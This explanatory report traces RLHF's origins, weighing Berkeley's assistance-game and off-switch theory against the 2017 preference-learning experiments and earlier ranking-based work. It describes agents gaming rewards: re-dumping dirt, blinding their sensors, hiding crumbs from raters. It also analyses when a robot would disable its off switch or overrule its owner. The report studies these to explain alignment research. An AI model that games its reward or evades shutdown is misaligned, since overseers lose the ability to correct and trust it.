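# Did academic reward-learning theory shape reinforcement learning from human feedback?

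## What is disputed, and the terms needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system is then trained to produce behaviour that the second model scores highly. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it said it had trained the chatbot with RLHF, and Anthropic and Meta used the method for their own assistants. RLHF is now one of several stages in turning a raw language model into an assistant, alongside training on worked examples and training on problems whose answers a program can check (Lambert 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

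People disagree about where reinforcement learning from human feedback came from. Some trace it to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues, who developed a theory of machines that do not know what humans want and have to find out. Some credit a 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Others point to older, less famous academic work on learning from ratings and rankings.

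The dates make these hard to separate, because two groups wrote about nearly the same problem within a year and at least one of them was reading the other. In June 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored, set out a formal theory of a robot that serves a human without knowing the human's goals. The same month, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written mostly by researchers at Google and OpenAI, discussed how to train an agent when people can check only a little of what it does, and it already mentioned the Berkeley theory. That August, Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Its main launch grant, $5,555,550 over five years, came from the funder Open Philanthropy, whose list of likely research topics began with teaching machines human values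 by watching people. The OpenAI and DeepMind experiments appeared in June 2017.

### From reward functions to reward models

In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), the designer first writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action. For a robot that cleans tables, the rule might give one point for every crumb wiped up. The robot then tries things, more or less at random at first, and gradually learns to do whatever raises its total.

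A vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt can get the most reward by dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again for ever, an example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take from a standard textbook. Rewarding a robot when a table looks clean does not help much either. Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) that the reward has to depend on the robot's sensors. Sensors are easy to fool, and Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot that switches off its own vision so that it finds no messes.

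In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the robot watches a person clear the plates and wipe the table, infers which reward function the person seems to be pursuing, and trains on it. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A person who always wipes towards the window may want the crumbs on that side, or may just like the view. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) adds that IRL needs good demonstrations, struggles to do better than the demonstrator, and assumes that people show the behaviour they would want from a machine, which they often do not. A person also cannot demonstrate table-cleaning for a robot with eight legs. The assistance game, the later name for the Berkeley theory of 2016, extends IRL to a game in which the human and the machine both aim to maximise the human's reward function, but only the human knows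 it.

A preference comparison requires much less of the person, who watches two short clips of the robot at work and picks the better one. The person has to recognise a cleaner table, but doesn't need to be good at wiping one or to design a scoring system. But an RL agent may need thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone will watch. Researchers therefore train a reward model to predict human judgements, and its output serves as the reward. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score attempts that no human has seen.

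RLHF puts these pieces in a loop. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe three processes running in parallel, which for the table come to this:

1. The robot practises, adjusting its behaviour to raise its score from the current reward model.
2. Every so often a person sees two clips of that practice, each a second or two long, and picks the one that comes closer to cleaning the table.
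3. The reward model adjusts to fit the person's choices so far, and the robot carries on practising against the new scores.

No one has to write down what a clean table is, but the loop works only as well as the person can judge the clips. If the robot sweeps crumbs under a placemat and the clip looks fine, the person approves it, and the reward model learns to score it highly.

With language models, the "clip" is a written answer to a prompt, and training usually happens in sequence. In Lambert's three steps, developers first teach the model to follow requests, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally apply RL. He also notes that little of classical RL carries over. An episode is just one prompt and one answer, whereas the robot has to plan a long series of movements, each of which changes the table for the next.

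Kaufmann and colleagues date the term RLHF to papers from 2021 onwards, several years after the experiments that people now cite for it. Academics had been calling their research preference-based reinforcement learning, meaning RL from rankings instead of numerical rewards, and many writers use the two names interchangeably. The choice of definition can unintentionally settle the dispute. RLHF began around 2017 by definition if it requires deep neural networks and pairs of clips, but much earlier if it covers any learning from human feedback. In this report, RLHF means fitting a reward model of any kind to human judgements and training an agent against it.

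### Three accounts of the origin

On the Berkeley account, RLHF applies an idea that Russell had been working on since he introduced IRL in 1998. The idea is that a machine should learn its objective from people rather than be given it. The assistance game extended this to humans who teach and answer questions as well as demonstrate. In that game, a human who only picks between two clips is a player with very few moves. Christiano and colleagues themselves remark that one could see their work as a specific instance of that framework. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents the Berkeley paper and the 2017 paper in neighbouring sentences as examples of learning from human feedback.

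The laboratory account credits Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper. Others had already learned rewards from human judgements, but on much simpler problems. Christiano and colleagues describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep RL, in which agents are built from large neural networks. On this account, they deserve the credit because a training method that needs thousands of hours of human attention is impractical for large systems, and they made the method practical by reducing that time. Lambert calls the 2017 paper "the primary reference". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, found "little mention" of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in the RLHF literature, which they attribute mainly to the engineering path that led to a stable method.

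The third account accepts most of those facts but weighs them differently. It emphasizes that the 2017 work scaled up an approach that already existed. Kaufmann and colleagues trace modern RLHF to two 2011 papers, one by Akrour and colleagues and one by Cheng and colleagues, that independently introduced preference-based RL. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as later papers by Akrour's group. In its announcement of the results, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI similarly says that others had explored machine learning with human feedback and that the new work scaled it up.

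All three accounts can be partly true. A researcher can take a worry from Russell, an algorithm from Akrour and a neural-network recipe from a colleague. In a chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* on preferences, Lambert describes the modern method as a convergence of three areas: the study of human preferences in philosophy and the social sciences, optimal control together with RL, and deep learning. The Berkeley theory does not obviously belong to any one of these, since it borrows from decision theory and from RL. The accounts differ on whether the 2017 authors would have done the same work at about the same time if the Berkeley theory had never existed.

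### Four meanings of "influence"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "influence", which covers at least four claims that need different evidence.

Supplying the method is the most demanding kind of influence. It requires that some step of the algorithm came from the theory, and that without it the 2017 researchers would have built something else. In the table-cleaning robot example, they would have learned from the Berkeley papers how to fit a reward to human choices, or how to pick which clips to show.

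Supplying the motivation means giving people a reason to attempt the work. The possible motivation here is the worry that a capable machine with a slightly wrong objective will do harm. Russell voiced this worry prominently, but Christiano and colleagues mention him alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so even if the worry clearly motivated their work, it would have had more than one source.

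Theory can also supply the terms in which people describe and defend a method, such as "value alignment", or the picture of a human who holds a hidden reward function and a machine that infers it. People can start using these terms after the method already works. The terms still affect who picks up the method and what they try next, but supplying them is different from inventing the method.

Lastly, a body of work may simply make later work happen sooner, even if no ideas pass from one to the other. A new research centre, a large grant or a respected professor taking a problem seriously can draw people towards it, and they may then solve it with tools from elsewhere.

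Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, separated some of these by having researchers grade, from 1 to 5, how far a cited work had shaped their own paper. A grade of 2 meant a small effect, such as an added sentence in the discussion, 4 meant an effect on a core part, such as the choice of theory or method, and 5 meant the work had motivated the entire project. The scale doesn't account for timing. It also ranks motivation above method, which is debatable for RLHF because several writers had raised the worry, while working algorithms were much rarer.

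### How far each kind of evidence reaches

A convincing case for influence would require showing that the later authors knew the earlier work, could not have found the idea elsewhere, and would not have reached it on their own. The last condition is nearly impossible to show. Four kinds of evidence are relevant to the first two.

**Citations** show that authors knew of a work by the time they published, but they are much weaker evidence of how it influenced them. Teplitskiy and colleagues asked 9,380 authors to grade 17,154 references, and 54% of the references had had minor influence or less. Authors had found only about 58% of them before the project or in its early stages, so many were added after the main choices had been made. The estimated chance that a reference had a major influence also rose with its citation count, from 6.2% for a work with one citation to 20.6% for one with 10,000.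 These are averages over many academic fields, for papers published in 2015, and machine learning may differ. A missing citation is ambiguous too. The silence about IRL that Lambert, Gilbert and Zick noticed could mean that engineers never used it, or that the general idea of learning a reward had become too familiar to need a reference.

**Personal contacts** can fill that gap, because ideas can spread through conversation without being cited. Teplitskiy and colleagues found that researchers rely on social contacts most at the beginning of a project, when influence on method or motivation would have to occur. In their study, *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021), researchers in 15 fields, not including computer science, reported how they had found the papers they cited and how much those papers had shaped their own. The analysis related their answers to physical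 distance. A contact shows only that influence was possible. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, is listed with a Berkeley affiliation in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. This places him at the relevant university in the relevant year but doesn't show what he heard there. Visitors may also have influenced their hosts.

**Matching mathematics** may be the most misleading evidence of influence, though it looks like the strongest. Two formulas can agree because one group read the other's work, or because both drew on the same older source. Christiano and colleagues turn comparisons into rewards with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, long before the Berkeley theory or preference-based RL existed. Independent discovery is also common, even for quite specific results. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, gives Cook's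 theorem in computer science and Kuratowski's in graph theory as examples. The two 2011 papers on preference-based RL are another.

A broad framework can also include models that came before it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a 2014 model by Fern and colleagues, in which a machine helps a person whose goal it cannot see, is a special case of their 2016 game. The 2014 model does not descend from the later game, so being an instance of a theory does not show that a model descends from it.

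The frequency of independent discovery also bears on timing. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched 12,564 influential papers for "siblings", papers that had displaced the same earlier work. They concluded that breakthroughs tend to come in multiples, as when Church and Turing separately reworked Gödel's incompleteness results in the 1930s, and that funding and collaboration affect how and when a breakthrough happens more than whether it does. If that holds here, someone would have scaled up preference learning eventually, and the dispute is about a difference of a few years. The inference is loose because the study detects siblings through citation patterns, which measure displacement rather than independence, and its data leave out conference papers, where much machine learning research is published.

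**Recollections** are the only direct evidence of motives, since papers seldom record why their authors started the work. Historians disagree about how far to trust them. Holmes, in *Historians and Contemporary Scientific Biography*, reports that some colleagues treat scientists' memories with "radical mistrust", because memory fails and because scientists have an image to protect; he had not found that stance necessary himself. A research fellow writing in Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute, argues that oral histories can correct the written record as well as add to it. With RLHF, the incentives that can distort memory are strong. ChatGPT's success gave people a reason to claim a share in the method, and the continuing debate over whether RLHF makes AI safer gives some of them a reason to distance themselves from it. Statements from 2016 and 2017 are free of that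 hindsight, though a laboratory announcing its own results has an interest in making them sound new. The grades that Teplitskiy and colleagues collected are also recollections, so the best available measure of what citations mean depends on authors correctly remembering what influenced them.

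## The Berkeley theory of machines uncertain about human goals

Stuart Russell's part in this history began in July 1998, when he posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) at a conference on computational learning theory, in the three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998). Its references include studies of trotting horses, foraging bees and firms' demand for labour, so he seems to have had natural behaviour in mind at least as much as machines. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) offered three algorithms and suggested using them to teach a machine a skill by example or to find out what a natural system is optimising. Neither use has much to do with a machine that harms people by pursuing the wrong goal. The Berkeley researchers took up that problem later and had to change IRL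 a good deal to address it.

### Why one behaviour fits many reward functions

Suppose a woman can spend each hour in the kitchen or the study, can move between them freely, and always goes to the study and stays there. Her behaviour is optimal under any reward function that gives the study at least as much as the kitchen. Rewards of 10 for the study and 0 for the kitchen fit, and so do 10 and 9. Rewards of 0 and 0 also fit, because every behaviour is optimal when the rewards are equal. A robot deciding whether to spend money on heating the study needs to know which rewards are right, but watching her for another year won't help, because the same behaviour fits all three.

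Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They worked out the full set of reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal, then used a rule of thumb to pick the one that separates the observed behaviour most sharply from the alternatives. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, can find it efficiently. If rewards may range from −10 to 10, this rule gives the study 10 and the kitchen −10. These values are arbitrary, as the woman may barely care which room she is in.

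In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir instead kept all the candidate reward functions and gave each a probability, which rises when the observed choices make sense under that candidate. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), uses their model of human choice. A person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 the choices are random and reveal nothing about the person's preferences, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best action. A machine that reasons this way ends up with a probability distribution over what the person wants. The Berkeley group built its theory on this distribution, which represents the machine's uncertainty about the reward.

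### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using IRL directly to make a helpful robot. The first is that a robot that copies the reward function of someone who wants coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise the person's reward instead. The second is that IRL assumes the person performs the task efficiently while the robot watches. Someone who wanted to teach a robot to make coffee would explain the steps, show it the spare beans and let it try, even if the coffee was undrinkable.

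Their 2016 paper therefore defines the assistance game, under its original name of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). It has these ingredients:

- a set of world states, and a rule giving the probability of each next state after both players act;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- a set of possible values for a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants;
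- a reward function that depends on the state, both players' actions and θ;
- a prior, meaning a starting probability distribution over the initial state and θ;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ are drawn at random from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. The robot never observes that reward, because it could otherwise learn θ from it. A solution is a pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), one per player, that together earn the highest expected total reward.

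The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the robot to ask questions. Both can still increase the reward for both players, since they make the robot better informed. This depends on treating the human as someone who plans, whereas the earlier model by Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the environment.

### Why the robot needs only its belief about θ

Cooperative games with private information are usually very hard to solve. Each player has to reason about what the other believes, including what the other believes about them. The general problem is NEXP-complete, and its known algorithms take doubly exponential time. An assistance game is easier because θ is the only private information.

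Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a construction from control theory to turn the two-player game into a planning problem for one agent. The agent is an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule covering every possible θ, such as "if you want soup, chop tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, slice bread". The human knows θ and can follow the rule. Any pair of policies in the game matches some strategy for the coordinator, and the players can carry out any strategy the coordinator might choose. Because the coordinator cannot see part of the state, its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The number of hidden states is just the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ.

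In any POMDP, the past matters only through the probabilities it implies for the hidden state. Here the world state is observed, so only θ is hidden, and the robot has seen exactly what the coordinator has. There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief about θ. If a week of watching the human and one clear remark from her would leave the robot with the same belief in the same state, it can act identically in both cases. The human needs to know θ, the state and the robot's current belief.

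The reduction assumes that both players carry out the same plan, which nobody can guarantee with a real person. Hadfield-Menell proves that an assistance game can have several stable pairs of policies, some worse than others, and that the robots in two optimal pairs can interpret the same human behaviour in opposite ways. Suppose a human who is trying out options repeats the ones that work, but the robot expects her to drop them. Each policy would work with a matching partner, but together they lead the robot to learn the reverse of what she likes.

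### Teaching with paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper has a small example in which the best way to act differs from the best way to teach. A human and a robot make office supplies. The human goes first and makes two items: two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot starts with a uniform prior over θ between 0 and 1.

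Once the human has moved, the robot has nothing more to learn, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it should then act as if it were certain that θ equaled its average under the robot's belief. If the robot knew that the human made two staples whenever θ was below 1/3, it would respond to two staples by acting as though θ were 1/6. Reward uncertainty therefore changes what a machine does only if it can still learn something, or if its planner avoids risk.

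An expert demonstrator ignores the robot and makes whatever she values most, which is two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. A robot that expects this will answer two staples with 90 more, and two paperclips likewise. It would answer one of each with 50 of each. The human's choice therefore determines the joint output:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Joint output | Worth to the human |
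|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

A human with θ = 0.49 values two staples at 1.02 and one paperclip plus one staple at 1. As an expert she therefore makes two staples, and the robot adds 90 staples worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She should do this whenever 51 is more than both 92(1 − θ) and 92θ, which holds when θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. The robot's replies remain optimal when she plays this way, so neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

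With expert demonstration, a human who prefers staples has θ between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average, and gets an average of 92 × 0.75 = 69. By symmetry, a human who prefers paperclips also averages 69, so the overall average is 69. With teaching, the human makes two of a kind with probability 82/92, and those cases average 71.5. She makes one of each with probability 10/92 and gets 51. The overall average is 71.5 × 82/92 + 51 × 10/92, or about 69.27.

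That gain is only 0.4%. A robot that ignored the human's move would make 50 of each, and the total would average 51.5. A robot that knew θ from the start would raise the average to 69.28. Nearly all the benefit comes from the robot learning something from the human, and teaching adds most of the little that remains. The example proves that expert demonstration is not always the best policy, but it doesn't show how much teaching helps in general.

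Their experiment bears more on that. A simulated human steered a robot around a small grid for half the available time, then the robot moved on its own. Rewards depended on a few points on the grid. A simulated expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. A simulated teacher also visited the other good area. Over 500 randomly drawn reward functions, replacing the expert with the teacher reduced the robot's average shortfall against a robot that knew the true rewards from 11.3 to 0.2 when three numbers described the reward, and from 16.1 to 4.3 when ten did. However, the teacher planned her route knowing the robot's learning algorithm, which few people could do. Hadfield-Menell later found that the robot learned best when it expected the human to be moderately reliable. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour, and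 if it expected perfection, too many different goals predicted the same route.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off. As Russell put it in 2016, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, posted in November 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether making the robot uncertain about its reward would remove that reason.

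The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can turn itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or press the switch.

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to the action being worth +1 and 0.3 to it being worth −1. Acting immediately yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human who knows the action's value will allow it if it is good and block it if it is bad. The robot then gets +1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.7. Waiting is worth 0.3 more than acting because the human prevents the expected loss of 0.3 from a bad action.

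Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the robot learns from the decision which it is. They compare this to a familiar result in decision theory, that free information never has negative value to someone who can use it.

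The argument fails if the switch has no connection to the action's value. If lightning turned the robot off half the time, waiting would yield 0.2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch. The argument also fails if the robot is certain of the action's value. A robot sure that its action is worth +1 gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the human might press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot without uncertainty has a reason to bypass the human unless she is perfectly rational.

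Soares and colleagues had earlier proposed altering the robot's goal so that it would let people turn it off, but this at best made the robot indifferent to being turned off. In the off-switch game, the robot instead does better by leaving the switch alone, and it has no incentive to press the switch itself.

### Objections to the off-switch result

Humans are not rational, and "The Off-Switch Game" gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch. In the numerical example, suppose the human makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.7 − e, and the robot should wait only if e is below 0.3, meaning that the human is wrong less often than the robot's own best guess would be.

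That seems reasonable, but it leaves the robot to decide whose judgement is better. Suppose the human errs 5% of the time but the robot estimates 35%. It will act at once and get 0.4, when waiting would have brought 0.65. The paper's model of human error is also rather optimistic, because it assumes that mistakes are random and become rarer as the stakes rise. It doesn't cover a person who approves a disastrous plan because the disaster is hard to see.

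Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive an exact formula for the robot's incentive to wait when its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The incentive equals σ² times the average rate at which the human becomes more willing to allow the action as its value rises, minus |μ| times the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. It therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decision tracks the action's value, and it shrinks as the robot's best guess moves away from zero in either direction.

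The prior can be wrong too. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem as a game of incomplete information, in which Nature first draws the action's value from a probability distribution that both players know. A real robot has only the distribution its designers gave it. If the action is good 70% of the time but the robot's prior is 99%, the robot will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time, so it will act without waiting for a careful human who errs 5% of the time.

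More data may not correct a prior that leaves out something the person cares about. Hadfield-Menell imagines a coffee robot whose owner usually orders rich drinks but sometimes picks a light one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot's model doesn't include the budget, so it treats the light orders as mistakes. It eventually becomes certain of what its owner wants and makes only rich drinks, overruling the one person who could correct it. In a formal version, he shows that a robot whose model is missing features keeps taking wrong actions with positive probability even after unlimited observation.

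A related objection is that as the robot learns, its uncertainty shrinks, and its incentive to defer shrinks to zero with it. One reply is that a robot that has learned the truth does no harm by ignoring a mistaken human. That reply holds only if the robot's prior allowed for the truth, so this objection and the previous one are the same worry at different times. Another reply, given in a footnote to the paper, is that even a robot that knows the human's goals perfectly may lack some fact about the world that she knows, and would still benefit from her veto. For this to help, though, the robot has to know that it might be missing something.

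Designers could also keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this reduced the value it produced. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm as the number of available actions grew. The researchers concluded that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct and an underconfident one would be ineffective.

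"The Off-Switch Game" also acknowledges that the human is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot could disable the switch and find out elsewhere whether the action was good before deciding, it would get the full 0.7 in the numerical example, against 0.65 for waiting for a human who errs 5% of the time. The game covers a single decision, and the paper leaves longer interactions to future research. The game shows that uncertainty about a competent human's goals can be enough to make deference worthwhile, but the paper doesn't try to establish whether a robot with the right uncertainty can be built.

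### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to get that uncertainty from a reward function someone has already written. The paper appeared in November, five months after the OpenAI and DeepMind experiments, so it cannot have shaped them.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths where possible and off the grass. She tests a reward function on maps with dirt, grass and targets, and it performs well. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so the reward function gives lava a meaningless score and the robot may drive straight in. Inverse reward design treats the reward function as evidence of what Alice wants, given the maps she had in mind, rather than taking it literally.

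The method needs a model of how designers choose reward functions, and it uses one similar to IRL's model of human choice. The probability that Alice writes a particular reward function is proportional to exp(β × the true reward that a robot following it would earn, on average, in the training environment), where β measures how good a designer she is. The robot applies Bayes' rule to the reward function she wrote to get a probability distribution over the true one.

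Suppose the robot initially considers lava equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The training maps have no lava, so all three values would produce the same behaviour there, and seeing Alice's reward function leaves them equally likely. Changing the values of dirt or grass would have changed the behaviour she was testing, so the robot ends up confident about those values but still unsure about terrain she didn't test.

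That isn't enough. A robot that maximises its average reward would use lava's average value of 0 and drive across, just as the office-supplies robot acts on the average θ. The planner is therefore risk-averse. It samples reward functions from the distribution and picks the path that does best under the worst of them. Because the worst value for lava is −10, the robot goes round it.

They tested this in a small grid world called Lavaland, with four terrain types, and counted how often the robot entered lava. In the simpler tests, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each terrain. One version had no lava in the training maps. In another, the robot's two sensors agreed during training, but at test time lava looked like the target to one and like grass to the other, so a robot relying on the first sensor would mistake lava for the target. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less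 often than robots that took the written reward function literally, and in these simple settings they avoided it reliably.

The harder tests had no lava indicator. The robot observed each square as 50 numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain, and 5% of the test map was lava. When the designer's reward was a linear function of the raw numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples each of dirt, grass and target, the results were about as good as in the simple tests. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into a known terrain type and the reward depended on its output. The classifier had to assign lava to one of the known types, and fairly often it labeled at least one lava square a target.

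The experiments are somewhat biased toward the method, because the researchers chose its planner after comparing several on the simpler versions of Lavaland. The choice mattered, since taking the worst case separately at every step was much more robust than taking one worst case for the whole journey. The planner also needed a reference point for "bad", and the average of what the robot met in training worked best. "Inverse Reward Design" suggests this was because the test maps resembled the training maps.

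Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a risk-averse robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expected the real benefit to come from using the distribution to decide what to ask the designer next. They also say the method can't be expected to perform well unless the prior gives some weight to the true reward function or something close to it, a condition that is also a problem for the off-switch game. If the robot described terrain by its colour values, a linear reward function probably couldn't express what Alice wants.

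### How small the solved problems were

In the paperclip game, each player makes one move and has three options. The off-switch game has a single decision. The grid experiment had at most ten reward parameters, and Lavaland had four terrain types. Several obstacles kept the problems this small.

Assistance games are hard to solve partly because the coordinator has to choose a rule telling the human what to do for each value of θ, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of values. Hadfield-Menell uses a cooking game with three ingredients and two recipes, in which each player can prepare an ingredient or do nothing. With four possible actions for each of the two recipes, there are 4² = 16 rules for the human, and combining them with the robot's four actions gives the coordinator 64 choices at each step. With ten recipes there would be about 4.2 million. His thesis includes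 a shortcut that relies on the human knowing everything relevant. The algorithm can compute her best reply to each robot plan directly, which leaves the coordinator only the robot's four actions to choose from. Later researchers have tried to take assistance games further, but the underlying planning problem is hard even for a single agent.

Even in a game this small, a robot that expects to be taught can learn more than one running IRL. A sandwich needs two pieces of bread and one of meat, while tomato soup needs one piece of bread, one of meat and two tomatoes. If the human starts with bread, the robot running IRL learns nothing, because both recipes need it. The robot that expects to be taught infers a sandwich, since someone who wanted soup would have started with the tomatoes. The pair can then finish in two rounds, whereas they might need a third if the first move were ambiguous.

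Inference is another obstacle because it requires solving many planning problems. To judge how likely Alice was to write her reward function, the robot has to compare it with others she might have written and work out how a robot following each one would behave. *Inverse Reward Design* avoids part of this computation by treating Alice as if she had given β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward function produces, then running ordinary IRL, but it still identifies planning as the bottleneck.

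The experiments also rarely involved real people. The human in the 2016 grid experiment was a program, as was the designer in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, however, reports a later study that recruited people to design reward functions for a robot. They wrote either one reward function for several environments or a separate one for each, and in the second case the robot combined them using inverse reward design. In a test with 80 participants, separate design tended to do better when each environment contained three or four of the five features that mattered. The two approaches did about equally well when the environments contained only two of these features or all five.

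## Learning from ratings and rankings before and around 2017

By the time the Berkeley theory appeared in 2016, groups in Texas, Paris, Germany and Oregon had been working for years on machines that learn from judgements. Mostly they wanted robots and game-playing programs to learn faster, or to learn at all when nobody could write a reward function or demonstrate the behaviour.

### A trainer with two keys

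In *TAMER: Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2008) let people train a Tetris program by rating its moves. In the fuller account, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the trainer has two keys, one for approval and one for disapproval. When the trainer presses a key, the program compares the press with the approval it had predicted for its last move and corrects its model. At each step, it makes the move with the highest predicted approval. It does not learn from steps without a key press, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied.

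TAMER learns a reward model from human feedback, as RLHF does, but does not train an RL agent on it. A person who approves of where a Tetris piece lands has already thought about the pieces to come, so the program can maximize immediate approval alone. Knox and Stone considered running RL on the learned model and judged it unnecessary computation.

Trainers' slow reactions were a bigger problem. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the program acts about every 0.15 seconds. Knox and Stone assumed that a key press responds to something 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. The latest action then gets no credit for the press, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

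Nine people trained programs to play Tetris and nineteen trained programs for Mountain Car. At least a quarter of each group could not program. By the third game, the Tetris programs cleared about 66 lines on average, whereas a standard RL algorithm that Knox and Stone tried reached about 30 after hundreds of games. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could teach the program any more. Human feedback let the programs learn with much less practice, but it didn't produce the best player. A genetic algorithm had reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games.

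Knox and Stone also suspected, but hadn't tested, that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so that a move praised in the first game gets no praise in the third. If they were right, that favors comparisons over ratings, because a person can pick the better of two attempts without keeping a fixed standard in mind.

### Ranking a robot's attempts

In swarm robotics, the goal is a behaviour of the whole swarm, and no person can demonstrate what one robot should do. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), wanted to train such robots using only an expert's judgement of which runs were better. The robot shows a run, the expert ranks it against earlier runs, and the robot fits a scoring formula to the rankings and then searches for a new run that the formula scores highly.

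To describe each run for the formula, the robot sorts its sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the fraction of time it spent in each. Suppose there are two clusters, spinning on the spot and following a wall. Run A divides its time 80/20 between them, run B divides it 20/80, and the expert prefers B. The robot finds the smallest weights that make B score at least 1 more than A, which are −0.83 for spinning and +0.83 for wall-following. B then scores 0.5 and A scores −0.5. A run spent entirely following the wall would score 0.83, so the score can steer the robot towards behaviour better than any the expert has seen. Clusters the robot has never visited have a weight of zero, so Akrour and colleagues added a bonus for unfamiliar behaviour.

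They tested this on a simulated robot with eight infra-red sensors, controlled by a neural network with 121 adjustable weights. The robot had to cross a maze, and in place of the expert, a program ranked whichever run came closer to the exit higher. The robot reached the exit after showing 39 runs on average. A version that used the expert's rankings directly, without learning a formula, needed 140. When two robots had to explore an arena together, the learned formula reduced the number of rankings about tenfold. On a 4×4 grid, however, a method that only sought novelty found a perfect route after about 20 runs, compared with 30 for the learned formula.

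This is nearly the whole RLHF loop, six years before the OpenAI and DeepMind experiments. It differs in scale and in the optimiser. The robot made random changes to its network and kept the ones that helped, whereas RLHF uses RL.

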